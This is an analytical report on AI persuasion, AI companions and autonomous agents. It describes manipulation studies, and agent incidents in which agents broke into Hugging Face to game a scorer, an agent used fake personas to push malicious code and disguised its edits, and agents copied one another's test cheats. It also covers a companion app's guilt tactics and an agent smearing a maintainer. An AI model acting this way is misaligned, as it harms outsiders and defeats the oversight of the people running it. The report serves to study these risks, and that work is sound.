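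The AI's lead came mostly from its speed. A debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while an AI produced 294 words in under a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters. People's sense of whether a persuader had lied was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were false.

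This is not obviously manipulation. Rational persuaders also supply facts, and an AI that wins by supplying more of them faster may leave people better informed. But nobody can check 37 claims in 15 minutes, and that many could overwhelm someone's judgment even if every claim were true. In that case the new opinions would probably have faded unusually fast, as opinions formed without much thought tend to, but the AI's effects lasted at least as long as the human persuaders' did. This is probably ordinary persuasion, done very well by models that are unreliable about facts.

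### How often a model manipulates, and whether it works

Akbulut and colleagues tested directly for manipulation in nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. In the finance version, participants split an imaginary $1,000 between a safe fund and a risky one. Two groups then talked to a model with a hidden goal of favouring one of the funds, while a third group read one-sided information cards instead. The first group's model was told to use manipulative tactics. The second group's model was not, and was told not to deceive. Participants then split the money again and decided whether to stake a bonus on their choice. The public policy and health studies had the same design, but used petitions and food supplements instead of funds.

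In the policy studies, the model instructed to manipulate used at least one of eight tactics, such as appeals to fear or false urgency, in 30.3% of its replies, compared with 8.8% for the model without those instructions. Both models changed more minds than the cards did, but the difference between the two models was not significant. In finance, the instructions to manipulate made a significant difference on only one of four measures. AI did worst on health, where the model without those instructions was less likely than the cards to strengthen people's existing preferences.

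How often the model used manipulation was a poor predictor of whether it succeeded. People were less likely to be persuaded when the model appealed to fear or guilt, and somewhat more likely when it disparaged other groups or raised doubts. These are only correlations, and a model may appeal to guilt because it is already failing to persuade.

The study counted every change of mind as a success, including changes that followed from good arguments. This is an important gap, because the results show that a chatbot with a hidden goal can alter people's choices, but not that manipulation caused the changes. The results also lend OpenAI some support. Success in one field did not predict success in another, and results in India differed from those in the UK and the US on most measures, so a company that wanted to rule out dangerous manipulation before release would have to run many large human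 studies for each important model.

### From a changed answer to a changed vote

Moving a slider on a survey takes little effort, so changes in stated opinion may not carry over into behaviour. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, tested this with 14,779 UK adults and real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament. To sign, participants had to go to a separate website and enter their name and email address. A conversation of about seven minutes with an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other, compared with a neutral chat.

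AI can change behaviour, but apparently not in the same way it changes opinions. The models and instructions that changed opinions most did not produce the most petition signatures, and fact-heavy argument, the best method for changing opinions, was the worst of eight for getting signatures. Opinions changed mainly among people who had disagreed, whereas the extra signatures came mainly from people who already agreed but had not yet acted. Predicting votes from the attitude experiments is therefore risky, because an AI that changes people's opinions may not get them to vote.

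Most of the effect on opinions also wears off. When participants in the contest with debaters were contacted again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In the same project, AI had persuaded people to give an extra 21p of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, compared with 7p for professional fundraisers. After four and a half months, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation.

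The biggest obstacle outside a laboratory is getting people to take part, since participants in these studies were paid to read what the AI wrote. In a hypothetical country of ten million voters, if a campaign persuades 2% of them to have a proper conversation with its chatbot and one in ten of those changes their vote, the campaign changes 20,000 votes. If the conversations take place months before the election and only a seventh of the effect lasts, that falls to about 2,900. Either number could decide a very close race but would not be noticeable in an ordinary one. Doubling the number of people who talk to the chatbot would change as many votes as doubling its persuasiveness, and would probably be easier.

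Zhongren Chen and colleagues estimated in 2025 that chatbots would cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, including the cost of getting people's attention, compared with about $100 for ordinary campaigning. That is a useful saving for a campaign, but it is a difference in degree rather than in kind. They also judged ordinary campaigning much easier to expand.

### Elections so far

The 2024 elections were the first big test of fears about AI and voting, and researchers found small effects. The Alan Turing Institute counted 16 viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes in the UK general election and 11 in the European and French elections combined, and found no clear sign that they had changed a result. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 political deepfakes from the 2024 elections. Half were not meant to deceive, and people could have made most of the deceptive ones cheaply without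 AI.

This is good evidence against the idea that fake images would overwhelm elections. It has much less bearing on conversation, which hardly any campaign was using at the time. That has begun to change. By 2026, as Hackenburg and colleagues note, both political campaigns and covert influence operations were reportedly using AI to hold two-way text conversations with the public. (Wrong answers from chatbots about how to vote are a separate problem, because they are errors and not attempts to persuade.)

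If anything here is new in kind, it is probably the ability to argue with millions of people individually and at the same time. Ten million conversations of 14 minutes each take about 2.3 million hours. Nearly 15,000 people would have to type full-time for a month to hold them, which would cost £28 million at £12 an hour. In 2021 a government or a large party could have afforded this, but a dozen activists could not.

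Coordinated false personas, the other candidate for a new kind of risk, predate frontier AI. Russia's Internet Research Agency employed hundreds of people to pose as ordinary citizens online in the 2010s. Its effect seems to have been slight. Gregory Eady and colleagues found in 2023 that 1% of the US Twitter users they studied had received 70% of the exposure to its posts in 2016, and they found no link between exposure and changes in attitudes or voting. An operation like that is also hard to keep secret. Journalists learned a great deal about the agency from Lyudmila Savchuk, who had gone to work there to expose it.

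AI removes the need for most of those employees. Daniel Thilo Schroeder and colleagues warned in *Science* in 2026 that "swarms" of AI personas could maintain consistent identities for months, join real communities and create a false impression of what most people think. Their paper is mainly a forecast, but one case suggests that single personas, at least, can pass unnoticed. Over several months in 2024 and 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their views. The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments, some in the voice of invented people such as a rape survivor and a trauma counsellor. Forum members credited more than a hundred of the comments with changing their minds, and the moderators found out only when the researchers told them. After an outcry the team decided not to publish, so its claim that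 the accounts far outperformed human users was never peer reviewed. People on that forum also want to hear opposing arguments, so they are unusually receptive.

### AI companions

The risks discussed so far all involve somebody who wants to influence other people. AI companions, chatbots that people use as friends or romantic partners, are harder to classify because harm may build up without misuse or any single severe event.

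Julian De Freitas and colleagues studied 1,200 farewells on six popular companion apps in 2025. In more than a third, the chatbot answered the goodbye with a tactic such as a guilt appeal or a hint that the user was about to miss something. In their experiments, these tactics led people to send up to 14 times as many messages after saying goodbye, mostly out of curiosity or annoyance rather than enjoyment. Appeals to guilt are among the eight tactics that Akbulut and colleagues count as manipulative, so on their account a companion app does process harm whenever it makes one.

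It is uncertain whether heavy chatbot use harms people. In a four-week trial with 981 people, researchers at MIT and OpenAI found that those who used ChatGPT most were lonelier and more dependent on it. The researchers did not control how much anyone used it, so loneliness could have caused the heavy use. Several American families have sued chatbot companies over the suicides of teenagers who had confided in a chatbot for months.

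If developers train a companion chatbot on what keeps people talking, and guilt keeps people talking, the chatbot may learn to make users feel guilty without anyone at the company deciding that it should. Something similar happened at OpenAI in April 2025, when the company withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o excessively flattering. The update's training had given new weight to users' thumbs-up ratings, and users' approval of pleasant replies helped produce a model that praised bad ideas.

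The definitions of manipulation in company policies are a poor fit for a lonely person's attachment to an AI companion. Google places its threshold under misuse, but a lonely person talking to a companion is not misusing it. OpenAI's category refers to "strategic distortion" and gives coordinated campaigns as examples, but no one is running a campaign in this case. The companies' experiments do not cover this kind of attachment either. Akbulut and colleagues list companionship and romance among the settings that still need study, and a single paid session would be a poor way to study an attachment that forms over a year.

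### Slow harm and social defences

Google asks for the same level of protection for the weights of a highly manipulative model as for those of a model that reaches its cyber threshold. It says it does not ask for more because the harm from manipulation would come at a "lower velocity" and society has workable defences against large-scale misuse.

The effects of persuasion fade, opponents can reply, and journalists and platforms have time to expose a campaign that needs months to work. AI can also help correct false beliefs. Thomas Costello and colleagues found in 2024 that a short conversation with GPT-4 reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory they held by about 20%, and that the reduction lasted at least two months.

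But a persuader does not always have to wait long for a result. A campaign that reaches people the evening before an election does not need the effect to last a week. Individual scepticism is also a weaker defence than one might hope, because people in the experiments could not pick out the false claims. According to Hackenburg and colleagues, labelling messages as AI-generated has not made them less persuasive either. The stronger defences are collective, such as rival campaigns, checks on who is behind an account and limits on automated messaging. Platforms could also take the simple step of limiting political chatbots to short messages sent at human speed. The experiments suggest this would remove the chatbots' advantage over expert humans, though not their ability to persuade.

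Part of the problem with AI companions is that the harm is slow. Unlike sudden harm, which gets people's attention, it may look like ordinary life until someone compares this year's figures with those from ten years ago. Society can't defend itself against slow harm unless someone is measuring it.

### Manipulation on the five tests

Manipulation fails the outcome test because governments and parties could already mislead large populations, and could have paid for millions of personal conversations. It also fails the repair test, since most of the measured effects wear off, and the permanent harms, such as deaths and lost savings, were also permanent before frontier AI.

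Large-scale AI influence also fails the defence test so far, because collective defences have held in the elections that researchers have studied, even though individuals seem poor at spotting falsehoods. The most likely change is greater secrecy, since an influence operation without employees has no one who might talk to a journalist.

AI companions come close to meeting the choice test. A model that learns to use guilt because guilt prolongs conversations has selected a harmful act as a step towards a goal, even if no person chose or approved it. However, by about 2021, the baseline for this comparison, social media feeds were already selecting enraging posts because they kept people scrolling. Those feeds chose among posts that people had written, whereas a companion writes its own appeals using information about the user's worries. It is arguable whether this is a difference in kind,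 and the evidence of lasting harm is too limited to settle the question.

Manipulation comes closer to passing the actor test than the other tests. With AI, a few people with a laptop can now hold persuasive conversations on a scale that used to require thousands of staff, and at their best AI systems are more persuasive than professionals. This is strong evidence of ability. However, investigators can name small groups that used AI for cyberattacks and the organisations they broke into, while there is no comparable record of a small group using AI conversations to seriously harm a large number of people. The case that manipulation is new in kind is therefore clearly weaker than the case for cyberattacks, and it rests mostly on what small groups could do next.

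## Agents that cause harm without a person directing each step

A cyberattack or an influence campaign normally has somebody behind it who wants the result. An agent can also cause harm that nobody wanted, which the choice test is meant to detect. Until 2026, most of the evidence for this came from simulations. In July 2026, agents in two tests, one run by OpenAI and the other by the UK's AISI, attacked real organisations without being told to.

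### Autonomy without capability, and capability without autonomy

On 1 August 2012, a trading program at the American firm Knight Capital started sending orders by mistake. It bought and sold shares for about 45 minutes before staff could stop it, and the firm lost more than $440 million. The program had very little capability but a great deal of autonomy, since no person approved any of the orders. It could not keep track of which orders it had already filled.

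AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, is by contrast highly capable but has almost no autonomy. It has predicted more than 200 million shapes, and working out one in a laboratory can take months or years. A biologist submits a sequence, gets a shape back and decides what to do with it.

An agent's capability comes mostly from training, while its autonomy comes mostly from permissions. A company can therefore remove much of an agent's autonomy in an afternoon by cutting its internet access or requiring approval for each purchase, but it can't easily remove a skill. Capable agents tend to get more autonomy because people stop checking a system that is nearly always right. A capable agent may also find access that its operator never meant to give it, as happened in July.

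### What makes a system more of an agent

*Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) treats agency as a matter of degree. It lists four features that make a system more agentic, especially in combination: underspecification, directness of impact, goal-directedness and long-term planning. *The AI Agent Index* (2025), a survey of agent products, uses the same features. It found that only 19.4% of the systems it covered disclosed a formal safety policy.

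Suppose a building firm tells an agent to get as many overdue invoices paid as possible by the end of the month.

Underspecification is the degree to which a system can achieve a goal without being told how. If a firm does not specify what its agent may write to customers, the agent has to choose a method, which could include an illegal threat. In an ordinary program, a person would have had to write that threat.

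Directness of impact is how far a system's actions affect the world with no person in between. A bookkeeper who reads every email an agent drafts can stop a threatening one before it goes out, but if the agent sends its own emails, nobody reads the threat before the customer does.

Goal-directedness is the degree to which a system acts as if it were pursuing a measurable objective. If the objective is the number of invoices paid, the agent does best by pressuring easily frightened customers, including some with good reason to dispute the bill, and it can do this without anyone wanting it to.

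Long-term planning means the system's decisions depend on one another over time. The agent might spend a week collecting public facts about customers' employers and families and use them the week after. A person who checked the first week's work would see only harmless research. Chan and colleagues also worry about harm that is delayed and spread across many people. Their example is a single rent-setting algorithm that may have pushed up housing costs across the United States, although no individual rent it set would have looked disastrous.

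Chan and colleagues relate autonomy most closely to directness of impact. In their view, many factory robots are highly autonomous but are not agents, because they do fixed work in a closed space. This helps explain why decades of automation are a poor guide to agents, since a robot arm can injure someone but can't choose to do so to speed up production.

### Error, hijacking, misuse and harmful means

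News reports about "rogue" agents run together at least four different things.

An agent can cause harm by mistake. In late 2025, a user asked the agent in Antigravity, Google's coding tool, to clear some temporary files, and it deleted the contents of an entire drive. The deletion was a malfunction, like that of Knight Capital's trading software in 2012, and did nothing to advance the task.

An outsider can hijack an agent by putting instructions into something it reads. In June 2025, Aim Security showed that hidden text in an email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to office files, leak confidential data. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said no customers were affected.

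Misuse is the familiar case, as when a criminal's agents took data from a software supplier's customers.

An agent can use harmful methods that nobody asked for. Anthropic (2026) cites MJ Rathbun, an agent built with the open-source tool OpenClaw. A volunteer who maintains matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts, rejected the agent's code. The agent published an article attacking him personally, to pressure him into reversing the decision.

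Only harm that an agent selects as a step towards a goal passes the choice test. In hijacking and misuse, a person chose the harm, and in an error nothing selected it as a step towards a goal. The categories also need different remedies. Backups, for example, limit the damage from errors but do not help against an agent that writes smears.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In the second week of July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of capture-the-flag tests. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them. These agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for download.

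Because of mistakes in the test, many of these agents had tasks that could not be solved as intended. Within hours they had a general way to produce the flags anyway, but their written reasoning shows they assumed that an automated scorer would read the record of each attempt and fail any agent that had got its flag improperly. Hundreds of agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, mainly to learn how this scorer worked. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never switched such a check on.

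The agents joined the attack even though they recognised in their reasoning that it was outside their task. They divided up the work, with one agent handing out roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active and others running experiments that risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, adds in a shorter post that agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, since most of their efforts to alter records were aimed at the scorer. An unreleased OpenAI model accounted for most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol for about 5%. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know its agents were attacking Hugging Face.

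The inquiry had serious limits. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and looked almost entirely at one week, although agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May. They relied on AI agents to read most of the transcripts. They could not run the main model to test what would have made it behave differently. OpenAI also had the right to redact, though METR says it redacted nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the report marks. Readers of the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation* objected to calling such an inquiry independent. The numbers and the sequence of events are probably reliable, but the report provides much less evidence of how common this behaviour was at OpenAI.

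### The UK test of Mythos 5

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a hacking exercise that the institute ran 122 times with seven models. AISI had left internet access on and switched off the developers' misuse filters to see the most the models could do. In ten runs, agents went beyond the limits of the exercise and took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them.

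In the worst case, the agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It posed as several invented people to press the project's maintainer to approve the code, and when somebody challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused. AISI noticed the behaviour on 28 July, three days after it began, and stopped the runs within about an hour. It found no resulting harm.

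AISI investigated whether Mythos 5 took the whole thing for a simulation, which would be the obvious innocent explanation. It had said in August that the evidence was mixed, and it looked further because people increasingly leave models to do long tasks without supervision, as AISI (2026) wrote in October. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026) describes how researchers gave the model a summary of what it had done so far and let it carry on. The model attacked just as often when they edited the summary to state that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. When they instead asked it whether going ahead would be harmful, it often agreed that it would.

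The model's mistakes about whether targets were real also ran in one direction. It wrongly concluded that real targets were simulated, but never gave the opposite error, that simulated targets were real, as a reason for its behaviour. Simple confusion should produce some errors of both kinds. AISI calls this pattern motivated reasoning, meaning that the model's reasoning favoured conclusions that let it continue.

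Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) came out the same day. Its replay figures, as Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports them, suggest that the set-up alone does not explain the attack, because three other models in the same position mostly left the project alone. Several figures for Mythos 5 are now in circulation, and they measure different things:

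| Measure | Mythos 5 | Other models |
|---|---|---|
| Runs of the UK exercise with an unsanctioned action | 9 of 43 | GPT-5.6 Sol: 1 of 35 |
| Replays, from one point in the transcript, in which the model began the attack on the project | 83% | Three others: 0–13% |
| Simulation runs with severely harmful actions | About 80% | Mythos 5.1: about 30% |
| Scenarios in a deliberately weakened test environment in which the model used outside files or passwords | 39% | Opus 5.5: 3.3%; Mythos 5.2: 3.1% |

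The third row comes from eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. The last row comes from Anthropic's November 2026 assessment of Mythos 5.2, as reported by Help Net Security.

The fall from 39% to 3.1% shows that developers can reduce this behaviour, at least in tests. However, the later model also more often voiced suspicion that it was being tested, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models improved because of better training or because they recognise tests. But in September, AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks of this type in simulations more often than the company's earlier models.

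A small rate can also be misleading when a company runs many agents. If each of 100 agents met a situation like those in Anthropic's test, and each had an independent 3.1% chance of using access it should not use, the chance that at least one would do so is 96%. The rate per task should be much lower in ordinary work, because the test was designed to provoke this behavior, but the number of tasks is also much larger.

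### Did anybody lose control?

The EU code defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. It lists possible sources, including deception, self-replication and resistance to having goals changed.

OpenAI's April 2025 framework has no category called "loss of control", but its research categories cover related model behaviors. The category on autonomous replication and adaptation includes resisting shutdown and acquiring resources. The one on undermining safeguards covers deception and sabotage of the measures meant to contain a model. OpenAI also warns that very fast AI research could outpace its oversight and threaten human control. The company's newer governance framework uses the term "loss of control".

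The EU definition is better for judging an incident because it describes what people can no longer do. Whether a company keeps control depends on its monitoring and containment as well as on how capable or dangerous the system is, so a company with poor monitoring could lose control of even a mediocre system.

On that definition, both July incidents were partial and temporary losses of control. AISI could not direct its agent for three days because it did not know what the agent was doing, but once it noticed, it could shut everything down within the hour. OpenAI was also unaware of the attack while it was going on, and it later deactivated the model responsible for most of it. Nobody has shown that either model resisted being switched off. People lost control because they did not know what the agents were doing. This is much less alarming than a model that resists shutdown, though people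 cannot use their ability to shut an agent down until they notice the problem.

### Who answers for an act that nobody chose?

No one at AISI chose to deceive a software maintainer, and no one at OpenAI chose to attack Hugging Face. Nor can anyone imprison a model or collect damages from it. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, a term Andreas Matthias introduced in 2004. He argued that it is fair to blame a machine's maker or operator only if that person had enough control over what the machine did, and that people can lose that control when machines learn.

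Chan and colleagues insist that calling a system an agent does not shift moral responsibility onto it. They compare the people behind it to employers, who can be liable for harm done by someone they hired negligently. This comparison addresses much of the problem. Although AISI's staff did not choose the deception, they chose to leave internet access open and to run the exercise without live monitoring. AISI reported that it was too slow to revisit those choices as models improved.

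Courts are also unlikely to hold a machine responsible. In 2024 Air Canada told a tribunal in British Columbia that its website's chatbot, which had given a grieving customer wrong advice about fares, was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal disagreed and ordered the airline to pay about C$800. The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. Matthias's argument depends on people being unable to foresee or control what the machine does, and each published incident makes that harder for a company to claim after a later accident.

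The gap is still widest where responsibility is divided among several parties or the operator cannot be reached. The person who started MJ Rathbun was anonymous when the article appeared, so the article's target had nobody to complain to. An agent may also combine one company's model with another's software and a third party's instructions. Each of the three may act reasonably and still contribute to a harm that none of them would have chosen.

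### Harm that appears only among many agents

According to METR, the group of agents at Hugging Face reached milestones that no agent could have reached alone. In the UK test, one agent left public messages inviting others on the same exercise to cooperate, and later agents found and reused the accounts it had left behind. Neither case shows how much acting as a group caused the bad behaviour, because nobody ran the same agents separately for comparison.

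*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) did make that comparison, in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent got a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code could not pass. The agent could stay honest by submitting correct code that failed or by reporting the fault, or it could cheat by writing code that exploited the test, which the instructions forbade.

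When agents running one OpenAI model worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, the agents could read a shared record of one another's work, marked as accepted or rejected. Of those that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Rejecting cheats did little to prevent more cheating. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing a cheat in the record, nearly always one marked as rejected. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

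Working in groups explains only part of the cheating. The rate was already 33% in the teams' first round, when the record of other agents' work was still empty. Vaid traced that to one sentence in the instructions, which said that code that passes the visible tests is accepted. Agents working alone with the same sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases. The record may therefore act mainly as text that suggests cheating is allowed and shows how to do it. In real use, though, such text will come from other agents' work.

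The effect also has limits. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Warnings from honest agents held cheating in the networks to 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% without them. When the networks moved on to a new problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the results are better evidence of how cheating spreads than of how often it begins in ordinary work.

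Srinivasan and colleagues, in *Aligning AI Teams* (November 2026), studied why teams of agents can act less safely than a single agent on software and consulting tasks. Much of the safety gap came from diffusion of responsibility. Agents in a team checked less and more often ignored a problem or passed it on, as people sometimes do when they assume someone else will deal with it. Group chats and mutual criticism did not reliably help, but naming one agent as safety lead did.

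In December 2025, *Distributional AGI Safety*, a paper by Nenad Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind, argued that very general abilities may first appear in a network of limited agents with complementary skills, and that safety research had concentrated too much on single systems. It proposed controlled markets in which agents deal with one another, subject to audits, reputation systems and human oversight. The paper reported no experiments. The events at OpenAI seven months later roughly illustrated its premise, since the agents pooled information in a way nobody had planned.

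Interacting machines have caused harm before. On 6 May 2010, trading programs reacting to one another helped send the Dow Jones index down about 9% before it mostly recovered, all in well under an hour. Those programs could affect one another only through prices and orders, whereas agents that read and write ordinary language can pass on a method, an excuse or a plan. A developer who tested Vaid's agents one at a time would have recorded 7% instead of 94%.

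### Artificial tests, weak security and careless instructions

Sceptics have good grounds for attributing some of this behaviour to the test conditions. The programmer Willison (2026) summed up the UK incident as AISI accidentally attacking other people while running models with their safety filters off. AISI largely agrees that its set-up helped to cause the behaviour. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude wrongly that it could not solve the task within the rules. Near-impossible tasks are well known to provoke cheating, and by one reader's account of the METR report, 30 to 40% of ExploitGym's target programs were impossible to exploit as intended.

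For these reasons, the rates are useless as estimates for everyday use. Nine runs out of 43, for example, is not the chance that an office assistant will invent a fake colleague. But the test conditions do not fully explain the behaviour. In some of AISI's runs, the agent broke the rules even though it had everything it needed to solve the task properly. The filters that AISI removed mainly stop people from misusing a model, so their absence explains why nothing blocked the attack, but not why the agent tried it. Faulty tasks are also common outside laboratories, where people routinely ask for things that the software, the budget or the law won't allow.

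The MJ Rathbun case is valuable because it happened outside any test, but it is also the best example for people who blame careless instructions. The operator later came forward anonymously and revealed that the agent's standing instructions encouraged it to hold strong opinions and not to back down, which is how it behaved. Similarly, OpenAI's agents had instructions to hack something, and AISI had not told its agent to avoid deceiving people, because such instructions had not previously seemed necessary.

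Better instructions would surely prevent some of these incidents, but not all of them. Agents are useful because nobody has to spell out every step, and no list could cover everything an agent must not do. A human contractor hired to test a network does not need to be told not to invent people to bully a stranger. Explicit rules did not always work either. Vaid's agents cheated despite a written rule against it, and Mythos 5 carried on after researchers told it that its target was real.

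Others call the incidents ordinary security failures, with some justification. Proper isolation would have kept both sets of agents away from the outside world, and Anthropic has described incidents of its own in which a misconfiguration connected models to the open internet after Anthropic had told them they were in a simulation without internet access. But a security failure explains only how harm got out, not why a system was trying to do harm, so both the security and the system need fixing. OpenAI draws lessons for both security and alignment in its technical report, and warns that persistence, a valuable trait in an agent, can amplify misalignment.

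### Agent risk on the five tests

Agent risk passes the choice test. In the Hugging Face incident, agents selected a break-in as a step towards a passing score, and no person chose or approved it. The test concerns only what selected the act and why, so it doesn't matter whether a model "wants" anything. The comparison with 2021 is stronger here than it was for AI companions. Systems of that time, including social media feeds, could exploit a badly designed score, but none could respond to a failed task by planning an attack on another company. The evidence comes from a small number of incidents, most of them in tests, so it establishes that the risk exists but gives little indication of how often it will cause harm.

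The outcome test gives the opposite result. People were breaking into companies, slipping malicious code into shared software and smearing volunteers long before 2021.

There is little evidence on the actor test. People with neither the skill nor the wish to attack anyone could cause an attack by accident through an agent, and they would be a new kind of actor. But OpenAI and AISI both employ experts who could have carried out these attacks on purpose, and the operator of MJ Rathbun could have written a nasty article without help.

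Existing defences have mostly held, so agent risk does not yet pass the defence test. A careful maintainer stopped the worst attack in the UK test, and AISI has since adopted or begun to build tighter isolation and live monitoring, which are further defences of the existing kind. AISI warns that in several cases the defences held only narrowly and depended on a person's vigilance. Monitoring is also becoming harder to do by hand. METR estimates that it used about $400,000 worth of AI processing, at list prices, to investigate one week of activity, and it had to delegate much of the reading to agents it considered unreliable.

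The repair test has the same result for now. Companies can restore deleted files from backups and remove malicious code, and stolen data was already impossible to take back. An agent that copied itself onto computers nobody could trace would be different, because people could no longer switch it off.

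## How the two framings find, measure and govern a risk

Premise 4 is that methods built on observed harm cannot manage risks like these. People who accept it usually favour a frontier-risk framing, which sorts and manages risks by the severe harm a model's capabilities could make possible. A near-term harm framing instead sorts and manages risks by the harm that systems in use do to identifiable people and groups. An analyst can apply either framing to any risk, whether a cyberattack or a biased hospital program, but the work looks different at almost every stage:

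| | Frontier-risk framing | Near-term harm framing |
|---|---|---|
| What people examine | What a model is able to do | How a system in use treats people |
| When | Mostly before harm | Mostly after harm |
| Evidence | Capability evaluations and threat models (step-by-step accounts of how an attack or failure would happen) | Incidents, audits and complaints |
| How they set severity | A high minimum, often in deaths or dollars | The injury to each person or group, and whether it broke the law |
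| Who is harmed | The public at large, mostly people nobody can name in advance | Particular people, such as patients denied care |
| Who must act | The few companies that build the most capable models | Also the hospitals, employers and agencies that use AI, and their regulators |
| Remedy | Delay, restrict or guard the model | Correct or withdraw the system, and compensate people |

In practice, each framing borrows from the other.

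### Google's thresholds, step by step

Version 3.1 of Google's safety framework, from April 2026, is typical of the frontier method. Suppose a small group with modest money and training wants to make a biological weapon.

Google starts by looking for the main foreseeable paths to severe harm. On one such path, a group planning an attack will probably get stuck wherever the work needs an expert. Google then identifies the minimum capability a model would need for the plan to work, and calls this threshold a Critical Capability Level. For this path, a model reaches the threshold if it helps people with low or medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI. A model below the threshold should not be able to contribute much to the attack, so Google considers it acceptable to release as far as this risk is concerned.

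Because models improve between assessments, Google also sets an alert level slightly below each threshold. In an invented example, a model would cross the threshold at a score of 80 on some test, scores rise by 5 points a month, and full assessments are three months apart. An alert at 65 then gives just enough warning. If progress doubles to 10 points a month, the alert has to be set at 50. Real thresholds are not defined by a single score, but Google says it may move its alerts or test more often when progress speeds up.

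Version 3.1 added a lower tier for harm that would be "significant but not severe". One threshold in this tier covers biological and similar weapons. Another covers models that can understand their situation and get around basic oversight well enough that Google cannot rule out that they would significantly undermine human control.

Google tests a new frontier model before its first release outside the company, and tests later versions again if they are materially more capable. Testers give the model tools and extra computing power, because users will do the same. If the model reaches an alert level, Google prepares a response plan, which usually includes security measures to protect the weights from theft and measures to make misuse harder, such as training the model to refuse, monitoring accounts and verifying users.

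The last step is to judge the remaining risk. For a model that has reached a threshold, staff write a safety case, an argument that the safeguards have made the risk acceptable, and a governance body inside Google decides whether to accept it. They consider how well the safeguards withstand attack, how widely Google will release the model, what rival models can already do and how often related misuse has happened. Past misuse is observed harm, which is inadequate under premise 4. Google also updates its assessments with what it learns after release.

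The final judgment is the least exact part of the method. Google admits that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis", and it gives no number for a severe harm or an acceptable risk. Aircraft regulators expect a catastrophic failure condition to be rarer than once in a billion flight hours. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, noted that frontier companies had almost universally left acceptable risk undefined, which gave them wide discretion just when they most wanted to release a model. The EU's code of practice tries to fix this by making companies set their criteria in advance, but each company still chooses how much risk to accept.

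### How much harm counts as severe

OpenAI sets different thresholds for severe harm in two documents. Its Preparedness Framework sets the threshold at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Its governance framework covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of property damage or losses in a single incident. An attack that killed 200 people would therefore exceed the death threshold in the governance framework but not the one in the Preparedness Framework.

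The lower threshold comes from California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which counts serious injuries as well as deaths. The law's definition covers harm only if a model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evades the control of its developer or user, or, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. A cyberattack that a person closely directs is therefore outside the definition, however much damage it does. Political manipulation is also outside it, unless it meets one of these conditions.

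A line drawn at a single incident also misses harm that accumulates through many small decisions. Over several years, the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly with the help of a program that treated foreign nationality as a sign of risk. Many families fell deep into debt, and the Dutch government resigned over the affair in January 2021. The state has since set aside billions of euros for compensation, but there was no single event to which anyone could attach that figure. (The program was far from frontier AI, so the Californian law would not have applied to it anyway.)

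The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the code of practice for the most capable models, sets three conditions for a systemic risk but no numerical threshold. The risk must be specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread widely through the products and services built on a model. The code also lists features that make a risk more likely to count as systemic, such as speed, difficulty of reversal and the ability of a few people to cause disproportionate harm. The last two are close to the repair and actor tests for a difference in kind, but the code does not require a comparison with the past.

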